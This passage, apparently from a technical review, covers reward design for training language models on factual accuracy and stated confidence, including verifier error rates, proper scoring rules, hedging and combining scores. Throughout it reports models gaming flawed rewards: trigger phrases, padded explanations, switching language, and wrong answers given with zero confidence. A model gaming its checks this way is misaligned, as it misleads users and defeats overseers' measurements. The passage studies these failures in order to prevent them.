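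An exploitable error is a false positive with a trigger that the model can learn to produce, such as a particular style or phrase. Suppose three of four answers correctly score 0.75, and the fourth contains a trigger and scores 1. GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If the error were random, the undeserved bonus would go to a different sort of answer each time, and the effects would largely cancel. But when there is a trigger, the bonus always reinforces the same feature, which then appears more often and is rewarded more often. An error that affects very few answers at the start of training can therefore come to dominate it.

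Researchers have planted such flaws. When a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer that contained a certain word, the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a different trigger, accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Unplanted flaws can be just as harmful. After one model was trained against a language model judge, 94% of its outputs were a single stock phrase that the judge wrongly treated as the start of good reasoning.

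Some errors follow a pattern that the model has no way to trigger. When the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong and by 9.8 points with all of it wrong. Popular myths could affect a factual reward similarly, since the model and the web pages would share the mistake. Models can also learn to avoid predictable false negatives. One model began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English.

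### How far the findings apply to factual claims

The evidence for all this is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Checking mathematics also differs from checking facts. A math checker compares a final answer with a reference, and its usual mistake is to reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), two configurations of the same checking library disagreed on 49.9% of answers known to be equivalent to the reference. A fact-checker has a reference only if its search finds one, and its mistakes depend on what is written online about the topic.

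The algebra behind J works for any verdicts, but it assumes that errors depend only on whether a claim is true. That is doubtful for facts, because a true claim about a small lender is far more likely to be rejected than a true claim about the S&P 500, so J is best measured separately for each topic. GRPO should amplify a trigger here as it does in mathematics, though probably more slowly. A trigger in mathematics can win the whole reward, while accepting one false claim among 23 raises factual precision by about four percentage points. The model would have to use the same trick in many claims to gain as much.

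*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (V, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test outside mathematics and code. A small model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Each case had ten features, such as the user's role, and a program could calculate exactly which ones determined the decision. The researchers trained the model with flawed verifiers while this program recorded the true score.

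One verifier scored explanations too highly because it checked whether the reasons were enough to settle the decision, but not whether each reason was relevant. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.87. Random noise in the verdicts only weakened the training, and using a language model as the judge did no noticeable harm.

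Before training, the team had shown each verifier pairs of explanations of known quality. They recorded how often it preferred the worse one (21% of the time for the generous verifier) and whether its scores were too high or too low overall. These measurements and a short trial run predicted the kind of failure that followed, but not how much damage it would do. Someone building a reward for advice could run a similar check with handwritten answers, including some that are padded and some with plausible false details. This would cost much less than a failed training run.

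Padding can raise a factual reward too. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model using the reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and found that 36% of its biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. The reward rose with the number of such claims. However, the other methods that produced long biographies had at least as many, and this run used only a tenth of the original training. The result shows that the reward can be exploited, but not that the model had learned to exploit it.

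### Better evidence and a better question

A verifier can't consider facts that its search tool leaves out. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive whose search tool returned at most 20 documents. For 1920, the tool reported "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. Verifiers that saw only this output accepted the claim that the archive held exactly 20.

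Jeffries took 46 false answers that the assistant gave because of such gaps, and two verifiers judged each one under four conditions. Each figure is the share of verdicts that accepted the false answer.

| Question to the verifier | Search output only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking whether an answer was correct was useless without the facts, and the facts helped only partly when the question was whether the answer was supported. All 46 answers were false, so the test doesn't show how many true answers the stricter setup would reject.

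The same thing could happen with S5 if a search returned "mortgages from 4.9%" without a date or the type of loan. The search tool should return the date of each page and indicate whether it has cut the page short or left out other results. This takes little compute. Retrieving whole pages instead of snippets takes more, because the verifier has to read them for every claim in every answer.

Sending difficult claims to people isn't a complete solution either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to check long GPT-4 answers by searching online. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. After their research, they became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. Human reviewers should probably see the claim and the evidence without knowing that a model they trust wrote the claim.

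### Adding a second verifier

A second verifier can recheck either the claims the first one accepted or the claims it rejected. Which is better depends on how the first verifier errs. The table uses the two sets of error rates calculated above, and assumes that the second verifier has the same rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

| First verifier | J with one check | J after rechecking acceptances | J after rechecking rejections |
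|---|---|---|---|
| Generous (FP 0.33, FN 0.11) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Strict (FP 0.04, FN 0.27) | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Rechecking rejections makes the generous verifier worse because it gives every false claim another chance to pass. Mathematics pipelines often recheck rejections, which makes sense because their rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer. For a verifier that a model might learn to fool, rechecking acceptances seems the better default, even if it means rejecting some true claims.

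Real verifiers make correlated errors because they learn from similar text and read the same search results, so a misleading page can fool all of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. The usual formula for the effective number of votes is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as two when r is about 0.44. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the effective number of votes above 2.3.

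This may be why Hobbs and Hinson's combined system gained so little. It beat two of its three models by 1.7 and 2.2 points of balanced accuracy, which raises J by only 0.03 to 0.04. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it was not clearly better than the third and strictest model alone. The system counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree, so it accepted more true claims than the strict model but caught fewer unsupported ones. It also had to run the strict model, which is slower and more expensive, on about four claims in five. Giving the verifiers different evidence, such as a lender survey for one and official statistics for the other, might make their errors more independent than using different models would.

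### Retraining the verifier

A designer can also train the verifier on labeled examples. This usually improves its accuracy on a fixed test, but the model it scores will produce answers unlike any in that test. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied this in mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They added a small language model to a rule-based checker to review the answers the checker rejected. This raised the trained model's average test score from 55.0 to 57.3 and lengthened training by 25.7%.

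They then retrained the small verifier. On a fixed test, the share of correct answers it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision improved too. But when they used it as part of the reward, the model being trained learned to exploit its errors, and the best average score was 55.6, lower than with the original verifier. Verifiers that gave a verdict directly were harder to exploit than those that wrote out their reasoning first.

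Retraining a judge on the inputs that have fooled it works better, but some weaknesses remain. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining cut the average number of false positives during a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented the earlier collapses. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. The designer therefore has to repeat the process with claims from the current model and pay people to label them each time. For a factual reward, the most useful examples are probably false claims that closely resemble true ones, since VeriFastScore's audit found that partial matches were a common cause of its false positives.

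## Scoring claims that state a degree of confidence

If the rate on new mortgages is 6.4%, "Mortgage rates are below 5%" and "Mortgage rates are probably below 5%" are equally wrong under a score that counts supported claims. A model trained on that score gains nothing by admitting doubt. The alternative is to score the stated confidence, and the mathematics for doing so is old and simple when someone else chooses the question. But a model that writes advice chooses its own claims, which changes what the same confidence score rewards.

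### Rules that reward honest probabilities

Let q be the probability that an answer gives to a claim, and let o be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A scoring rule computes a score from q and o. The rule is proper if a speaker who believes the claim has probability p maximizes their expected score by stating p. It is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a lower expected score.

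Here are the two most common rules, written as rewards so that higher is better. The first is the Brier score used earlier for forecasts, with its sign reversed.

Brier: −(q − o)²

Logarithmic: ln q if the claim is true, ln(1 − q) if it is false

The proof for the Brier rule takes one line. The claim is true with probability p, which gives a reward of −(1 − q)², and otherwise the reward is −q². The expected reward is therefore

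−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The speaker controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so the speaker does best by stating their actual confidence. The second term is the penalty for being unsure, which is 0.25 for a claim held at 50% and about 0.01 for one held at 99%.

Other sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between q and o, and the speaker is 70% sure. Saying 70% gives an average penalty of 0.42, while saying 100% gives only 0.30, so the rule rewards overconfidence.

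The logarithmic rule is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A false claim stated with 99% confidence loses 0.98 under the Brier rule and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. At 99.99%, the Brier loss is still about 1, while the logarithmic loss doubles to 9.2. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so programs usually clip q to keep it away from 0 and 1.

### When the model chooses its claims

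Suppose each claim in an answer scores b − (q − o)², where b is a constant, q is the stated probability that the claim is true, and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A claim that the model believes with probability p, and honestly reports as such, then has an expected score of b − p(1 − p). The value of b doesn't affect the model's best answers to a fixed set of questions, but if the model chooses which claims to make and omitted claims score zero, adding a claim raises its expected total only when p(1 − p) is less than b.

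At b = 1, every claim adds at least 0.75 to the expected score, so the model maximizes its score by making as many claims as it can, starting with trivia. At b = 0.16, a claim raises the expected score only if p(1 − p) is below 0.16, which means the model's confidence p is above 0.8 or below 0.2. A designer who wants a cutoff of t, for any t above one half, can set b to t(1 − t).

The designer must also choose whether to add up the claims' rewards or average them. Averaging makes b irrelevant, as long as every answer contains at least one claim. A new claim then raises the score only if its p(1 − p) is below the average for the claims already in the answer.

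The table applies three versions to the mortgage answer. It assumes that the model honestly states a confidence of 95% in S1 and S3, 99% in S2, 70% in the stock forecast (S4) and 60% in the mortgage rate (S5). Each figure is the expected reward by the model's own lights. (In practice a base rate would have to stand in for the outcome of S4.)

| Change to the answer | Sum, b = 1 | Sum, b = 0.16 | Average, b = 1 |
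|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.45 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Delete the forecast (S4) | 3.66 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Delete S4 and S5 | 2.90 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Keep only the arithmetic (S2) | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Add five obvious facts, each held at 99% | 9.40 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Summing with b = 1 rewards length, while averaging rewards an answer that makes one safe claim and stops. The middle column is the most reasonable, but it still rewards the model for deleting the forecast, which is probably the claim that matters most to someone choosing between a mortgage and an index fund. Including the obvious facts raises the score in every column.

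The lower cutoff also lets a model gain reward by inventing endless unlikely claims. At b = 0.16, "There is a 1% chance that your lender will forgive the loan" scores about 0.15 on average. Rewarding only true claims prevents this. If a claim scores o − c − (q − o)², where c is a fixed deduction, one stated at the model's actual confidence p scores p² − c on average. With c = 0.64, that average is positive only when p is above 0.8.

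That rule still rewards trivia. A possible remedy comes from *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024), which presents a method for grading the written reviews that students give each other's homework. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of several submissions for the same problem and lists the points they make. Each point's prior, meaning the probability someone would assign to it before reading the homework, is the share of submissions to which it applies. A student who doesn't mention a point gets the score for reporting the prior. Students therefore can't choose what to be graded on, and they gain little by saying what was already likely.

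The same idea works with the Brier rule. If π is the prior for a claim, the reward can be the improvement over simply stating π:

(π − o)² − (q − o)²

An honest claim scores (p − π)² on average, where p is the model's stated confidence and π is the prior. "Share prices can fall" scores nothing because anyone would have put it at 99%. The remark about a forgiving lender also scores nothing. The forecast in S4 scores 0.04 on average if the prior was 50% and the model has good reason to say 70%.

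Wu and Hartline's scores ranked the reviews much as the instructor did, and they matched students' overall grades more closely than the instructor's scores for the reviews did. But Wu and Hartline assumed that a reviewer either knows a point or knows nothing about it, so the test didn't cover intermediate confidence. To score advice this way, someone would also have to produce the list of points and the priors for every training question. Like Core's weights, this reward needs a relevance check, because a claim can be surprising and still useless.

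### Why single answers need a bonus for being right

A model that answers a single factual question also chooses its claim, because it picks the answer. Under the Brier rule alone, its best choice is an answer it knows is wrong, stated with 0% confidence, which earns the maximum reward of 0.

Models do learn to earn reward by giving wrong answers with no confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards on four sets of questions. With the Brier or logarithmic rule alone, accuracy fell almost to zero on all four. Under rewards with this kind of flaw, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

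*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple solution called RLCR. It gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, so the reward is o − (q − o)². An answer given with true confidence p earns p² on average. This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence.

If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest answer earns p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic rule raises the break-even point to about 0.648. Tan and colleagues tested these versions on questions about supplied passages, with the relevant passage missing for some questions.

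| Reward | Honest answers pay above | Accuracy, easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness, Brier penalty (RLCR) | 0 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness, double Brier penalty | 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness, logarithmic rule | 0.648 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The flawed rewards did proportionally more damage on hard questions, as expected from the break-even points. The double penalty barely affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost nothing on another, so a pilot run on questions like the first set could easily miss the flaw. Clipping the stated confidence and shrinking the logarithmic term removes the incentive to be wrong, and training with a reward scaled this way preserved accuracy.

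Tan and colleagues also compared rules that are all safe in this sense but punish overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. As expected, the trained models generally leaned toward whichever error was punished less. For advice about drug doses, a designer might reasonably choose a rule that punishes overconfidence more.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions of the same kind. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how uncertain the answer was, and a confidence. Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%. On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the uncertainty analysis. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to analyze its uncertainty only reduced its error from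 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without the analysis.

RLCR's calibration transferred only partly to six other sets of questions. Its calibration error on them was 0.21, which was much better than the 0.46 from ordinary training but would still mislead users. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted one another.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of deliberate errors in another way, by training only the model's stated confidence. The model writes its answer first, and the method freezes that answer before scoring the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, with a clipped logarithmic rule. The training can't reward a worse answer because it never changes the answer, so no bonus for correctness is needed.

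Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave almost all its answers to trivia questions a confidence of 8 or more. Training reduced its calibration error on these questions from 0.346 to 0.023 and left accuracy at 63%. With no further training, the error also fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions, but it stayed at about 0.29 on common-sense questions. Freezing the answer is the safest design if the only goal is to attach accurate confidence scores to what a model already says, but it can't teach the model to give better answers.

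### Scoring confidence in long answers

A long answer contains many claims, and a reader may need only one. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores the forecasts that a reader makes after reading the text. A reader who hasn't seen the correct answer gets a paragraph and a related question, then assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

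Suppose the question asks for the interest rate on a new mortgage, and the right answer is 6.4%. If the paragraph gives that figure "with 60% confidence", the reader might assign it a probability of 0.6, for a reward of −0.51. If the paragraph states a wrong rate without hedging, the reader might assign the right one a probability of 0.01, for a reward of −4.6. Leaving out the rate doesn't help, because the reader is instructed to ignore any background knowledge. Adding more claims as padding doesn't help either, because the number of claims doesn't affect the reward.

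Training took four steps:

1. Take questions with known answers from a trivia dataset and turn each one into a request for a paragraph.
2. Sample many paragraphs per request from Llama 2 7B. Have a stronger model summarize them, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appears, and fine-tune Llama on the summaries.
3. Train a cheap substitute for the reader, in which one model lists the answers that a paragraph suggests and another gives each a probability.
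4. Train the Llama model by reinforcement learning on the substitute's forecasts, with a drift penalty and a further penalty if the probabilities don't add up to 1.

The resulting model was much better calibrated than a Llama model trained only to be factual, and at least as accurate. This held when people made the forecasts. It also held when a simulated reader made them on science and biomedical questions outside the training data.

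The method also transferred to biographies, where the team scored accuracy claim by claim. Even the model from step 2 was more accurate than the one trained by reinforcement learning to be factual. Band and colleagues attribute this to its higher proportion of less precise claims, which still count as correct. In one sample, the fully trained model expressed uncertainty about where the racing engineer Rory Byrne was born but used "certain" for the claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars.

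For advice, the hidden questions would have to be ones the user needs answered before deciding, such as what the current mortgage rate is or how much early repayment usually costs. Trivia datasets don't contain these questions, so someone would have to write them.

*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores the text directly. The model writes a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and a checker uses retrieved evidence to grade how factual the sentence is on the same scale. After both numbers are rescaled from 0 to 1, the reward is essentially the logarithmic rule averaged over sentences. The researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions about topics people had raised with chatbots, with a frozen copy of the model as the checker.

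When the trained model rated the sentences of a fixed text, its calibration error was 2.5%, compared with 15.2% after supervised training alone. On biographies, which it hadn't trained on, the error was 4.2% instead of 25.8%. The errors were larger when the model wrote its own text (8.2% and 11.1%), but well below those of supervised training. The trained model was about 20 times faster than a leading method that estimates confidence by sampling many answers and comparing them.

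LoVeC's reward has the flaw that Tan and colleagues describe, because it gives an invented sentence honestly marked with low confidence almost as many points as a true one marked with high confidence. In the code that Zhang and colleagues print, a fully true sentence marked 10 earns 33.1 points, and a completely false one marked 0 earns 31.6. A sentence that is 70% likely to be true and honestly marked 7 earns only about 28.6 on average. A model that learned to exploit this would replace its uncertain sentences with obviously false ones marked 0.

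Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of this. Length and factual accuracy stayed about the same, and a manual review of 100 samples found no repetitive or formulaic text. But they trained for only one pass through the data, with a drift penalty, and longer training might give different results. A larger bonus for true sentences would be a sensible precaution.

Whatever the scoring rule, the model learns to predict the verifier's verdicts, which only approximate the truth. The best confidence to state is therefore the chance that the verifier accepts the claim, which is FP + J × p, as in the previous section. With the generous verifier (FP 0.33, J 0.56), the model scores best by stating 83% for a claim it holds at 90%, and 33% for one it knows to be false. With the strict verifier (FP 0.04, J 0.69), it should never state more than 73%. If the error rates are stable, a designer can correct for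 this after training by subtracting FP from the stated confidence and dividing by J. The correction needs separate values of FP and J for each topic, because error rates differ by topic.

### Turning "probably" into a number

Most advice expresses confidence in words, so a scorer has to translate them. One source is research in which people say what probability a phrase suggests to them. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, draw on a review of such studies for a scale that includes these steps:

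| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20–30% |
| Possible | 40–55% |
| Likely | 55–70% |
| Quite likely | 70–80% |
| Very likely | 80–90% |
| Certain | Above 90% |

If a phrase isn't on such a list, a language model can estimate its value from the phrases that are, as Band and colleagues had Claude 2 do for their biographies. If "probably" counts as "likely", the scorer could use the midpoint of its range and treat S4 as a forecast of about 63%.

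A single number hides disagreement between readers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, instead represent the confidence that a sentence conveys as a spread of probabilities. The Brier rule extends naturally to this. If readers' interpretations have mean m and variance v, their average reward is

−(m − o)² − v

Suppose half of readers take "probably" to mean 50% and the other half 90%. The word then scores 0.04 worse than "70%" would, whether or not the claim is true. This is a good reason for the model to give a number, at least where it has a real basis for one.

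Yeh and colleagues use their spreads to revise answers after the model has written them. They estimate how confident an answer sounds, adjust that figure using past answers of known accuracy, look up phrases that match the adjusted figure, and have a model rewrite the answer with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58%. However, language models supplied the interpretations in their phrase list, and people may read the same phrases differently. Their new measure of error also penalizes a wrong statement less when readers disagree about how confident it sounds, so using it as a training reward would encourage ambiguous hedges.

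Eikema and colleagues' own method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, teaches a model to choose its hedges by imitation. For each question it does the following:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split the answer into separate assertions.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each as the share of its other sampled answers that don't contradict it.
4. Pick the phrase for that confidence from the scale.
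5. Rewrite the answer with the phrase included.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and fine-tuned the model on the rewritten versions. They skipped step 2 because nearly all the answers made a single assertion. They then measured how well the hedges matched the model's consistency, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no relationship. A 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.52 at first, 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after fine-tuning. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points, depending on the questions.

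This method takes fewer resources because it needs no fact-checker, but the hedges then reflect the model's consistency rather than the truth. If a model repeats the same myth in all ten samples, training teaches it to state the myth as certain. The method is better suited to preparing a model for reinforcement learning, which is how Band and colleagues used the summaries, than to replacing a factual score.

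### When a hedge informs the reader

Without such training, the hedges in chatbots' answers convey little. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models included no hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers. That figure slightly overstates the problem, because the raters counted phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" in a separate category.

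Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and the others 40.2%, so the hedges carried some information. But given one wrong and one right answer picked at random, the wording would identify the wrong one only 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. Removing the key detail forced the models to guess what the question was about, yet they hedged wrong answers only slightly more often (27.3% against 22.3%), a difference that could be due to chance.

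A hedge is informative only if the model uses it more for some claims than others, so adding more hedges isn't enough. Suppose 70% of a model's claims are true and it marks every one "70% sure". The model is perfectly calibrated, but the reader can't tell which claims to double-check. Its average Brier penalty is 0.21. If the model could sort the claims into two equal groups, one 90% true and the other 50% true, and state those confidence levels, the penalty would fall to 0.17. A proper scoring rule therefore rewards the sorting, although the gain of 0.04 per claim is small compared with the scoring errors an unreliable verifier can introduce.

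Some hedges serve only to avoid a penalty. "Mortgage rates may be below 5%" is hard to refute whatever the actual rate is, so a verifier that checks the sentence literally will nearly always accept it. The scorer should instead extract "Mortgage rates are below 5%" with a stated confidence of about 50%. Under the rule that compares a claim with its prior, the model gains only if 50% is a better estimate than the prior. The scorer should also assign a confidence to claims without a hedge, perhaps 97%, because otherwise the model could avoid the confidence score by sounding certain.

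Whether a hedge is precise enough depends on the decision. In the earlier example, the user who values every dollar equally should choose the index fund if the chance of a good decade for stocks is above 42%, while the user who loses sleep over debt should choose it only if the chance is above 75%. "Likely" (55–70%) is precise enough for both users: the first should buy the fund and the second should pay down the mortgage. "Quite likely" (70–80%) is not precise enough for the second user, who needs a number because the 75% threshold falls inside that range. "Stocks may do well" is too vague for either user to make a decision.

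## Combining the factual score with a preference score

A factual score doesn't measure whether "I would pay down the mortgage" (S8) is good advice, and a preference judge may not notice that "Mortgage rates are now below 5%" (S5) is false. GRPO needs one number per answer, so the designer has to merge the two scores. There are four main ways to do this:

- Routing uses a classifier to sort the prompts. Answers to factual questions get the factual score, and all other answers get the preference score.
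- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results.
- A gate gives an answer its preference score only if every claim passes the fact-check, and zero otherwise. The simplest gates leave out the preference score and give every passing answer 1.
- A factual minimum makes the preference score as high as possible while keeping the factual score above a set level.

The table applies them to four versions of the mortgage answer, with invented preference scores. The last version adds a second false claim that makes the advice more persuasive.

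| Version of the answer | Factual precision | Preference score | Average of the two | Gate | Preference, with a minimum precision of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Without the false rate (S5) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Without S5 or the recommendation (S8) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Original plus a second false claim | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 | Below the minimum |

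The designer wants the second version to win, but under routing it never wins outright. If the classifier treats the mortgage question as a matter of judgment, only the preference score counts, and the version with two false claims comes first. If the classifier treats it as factual, the second and third versions tie, so the recommendation adds nothing to the score.

Under the average, the second version scores highest, but only with some weights. If preference counts three times as much as precision, the last version wins by 0.83 to 0.78. The second version also scores highest under the gate, but the original and the last version both get zero, so adding another error to an answer that already has one doesn't lower its score. Under the minimum, the original scores highest because precision above 0.7 adds no reward, so the model can give up the excess precision to include a persuasive false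 claim.

### Routing by type of question

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used an early form of routing to train Llama 2 70B. The model itself labeled each prompt by whether it needed a factual answer. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" did, for example, while a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon did not. The team then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers instead of numerical rewards. Every prompt could supply a pair chosen for general quality, and factual prompts could supply a second pair, in which the better answer had the larger share of correct facts.

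The team also tried several alternatives. Each row shows how often the resulting model beat one trained on quality pairs alone and what share of the facts in its biographies were correct.

| Training pairs | Wins | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality pairs only | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| Factual pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Both, with factual pairs for factual prompts | 51.7% | 44.9% |
| Both, with factual pairs for all prompts | 46.8% | 46.8% |
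| Both, checking only the sentences labeled factual | 51.3% | 42.9% |
| Both, using a weighted sum to choose the second pair | 50.1% | 45.1% |

Routing kept the fact-check from damaging answers that didn't need it, but it lowered accuracy by about two points, and its advantage over a weighted sum was small. As a second safeguard, the team discarded any factual pair whose two answers differed by more than half a point on a five-point quality scale, so the factual training could not teach the model to prefer a much worse answer.

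Routing works poorly for mixed questions. One question asked whether the pursuit of engagement causes most of the internet's problems. The model labeled it not factual, although a good answer would contain many checkable claims. The mortgage question could easily get the same label, and its answers would then get only a preference score. Training on that score alone can make answers less accurate. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on only a model judge's overall rating, the share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%.

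In the table, sorting sentences instead of prompts removed nearly all the gain in accuracy, even though it seems the natural solution for mixed answers. Lin and colleagues think this happened because their sentence classifier made too many mistakes. Claimify later sorted about 92% of sentences correctly, so sorting by sentence may work better with a newer extractor.

### A weighted sum

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues add three terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1, and any other answer gets

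F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × [1 if the answer beats the reference, 0 otherwise]

As before, T is the number of claims and F is the number supported. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra claim add less than the one before. The third term is a preference score. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model writes a reference answer to the question, compares it with the answer being scored, and picks the better one. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and preference count. With λ at 0.01 and μ at 0.1, a mortgage answer that beats the reference scores 0.60 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.71.

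The extra 1 in the denominator also prevents a model from getting full marks for precision by stating a single safe fact. An answer with one true claim scores only 0.5 on the first term, while an answer with ten true claims scores 0.91.

The reward includes a preference term because an answer can score high on both precision and detail and still be useless. In an early experiment, the team asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

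The researchers trained the model with different versions of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. They used GPT-4o to judge the comparisons with the original model.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
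| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. The team found that its answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Adding the preference term to the precision term lowered precision by only 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 10.9 points. The team chose this version as its main model, so its headline results did not involve the detail term.

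The effect of the detail term is less clear than it appears from the table. With λ at 0.01, increasing the supported claims from 30 to 38 adds only about 0.002 to the reward. That seems too little to explain a precision gain of nearly five points, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of it.

The reinforcement learning also produced only part of the improvement. Supervised training on the model's own most accurate answers came first and had already raised precision to 55.9%, with a win rate of 51.0%. The main model won 65.2% of comparisons on one set of questions, but only 50.4% and 52.8% on two sets drawn from real users' requests. The training questions all asked for facts, such as how credit card interest works, so the experiment doesn't show how the reward would affect recommendations.

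A weighted sum lets a model trade any quality for any other, and here the trade-off between accuracy and preference depends on the length of the answer. Suppose S5 makes the case for early repayment look stronger, and the mortgage answer loses the comparison without it. Deleting S5 raises the first term from 0.60 to 0.75, which more than makes up for losing 0.10 on the third. But in an answer with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, deleting one false claim gains only 0.018, so the model scores higher by keeping it. At 75% precision, the gain equals the loss at about seven claims, and a typical 14-sentence response has 23. A fixed deduction for each false claim would remove this dependence on length, though it would also discourage long answers.

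The detail term also encourages the model to make less certain claims. Without it, adding a claim to the same 40-claim answer raises the expected reward if the claim has at least a 73% chance of being supported. With λ at 0.1, a 65% chance is enough. This fits the last row of the table, where the model made many more supported claims but also more unsupported ones.

A comparison with a fixed reference also loses its effect as the model improves. If the model's answers beat the reference 95% of the time, all four answers win in 81% of groups. In those groups, the preference term cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Comparing the answers with one another, or with a more recent version of the model, would avoid this.

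### Other scores in the sum

Li and colleagues also use a weighted sum for their mostly factual reward, with a weight of only 0.1 on general preference. The factual weights add up to 1 and cover how many of the checklist's facts the answer includes, how accurately it states them, and how truthful all its claims are. They varied the factual weights when training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared the trained versions with the original model.

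| Weight on truthfulness | Weight on the checklist scores | Correct facts in biographies | Wins on LongFact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 61.2% | 94.6% |
| 0 | 1 | 48.8% | 95.0% |

Before training, 46.8% of the facts were correct. Rewarding truthfulness alone produced the most accurate biographies, but they left out much of what a good answer needed. The small preference weight didn't prevent this, but the checklist did. In another run, which started from a model already trained to follow instructions, the team dropped the preference score, and the model still won 97.6% of these comparisons. For factual questions, a checklist of what to cover can largely replace the preference judge. A checklist for the mortgage question would have to cover the choice itself and the reasons on each side as well as the facts.

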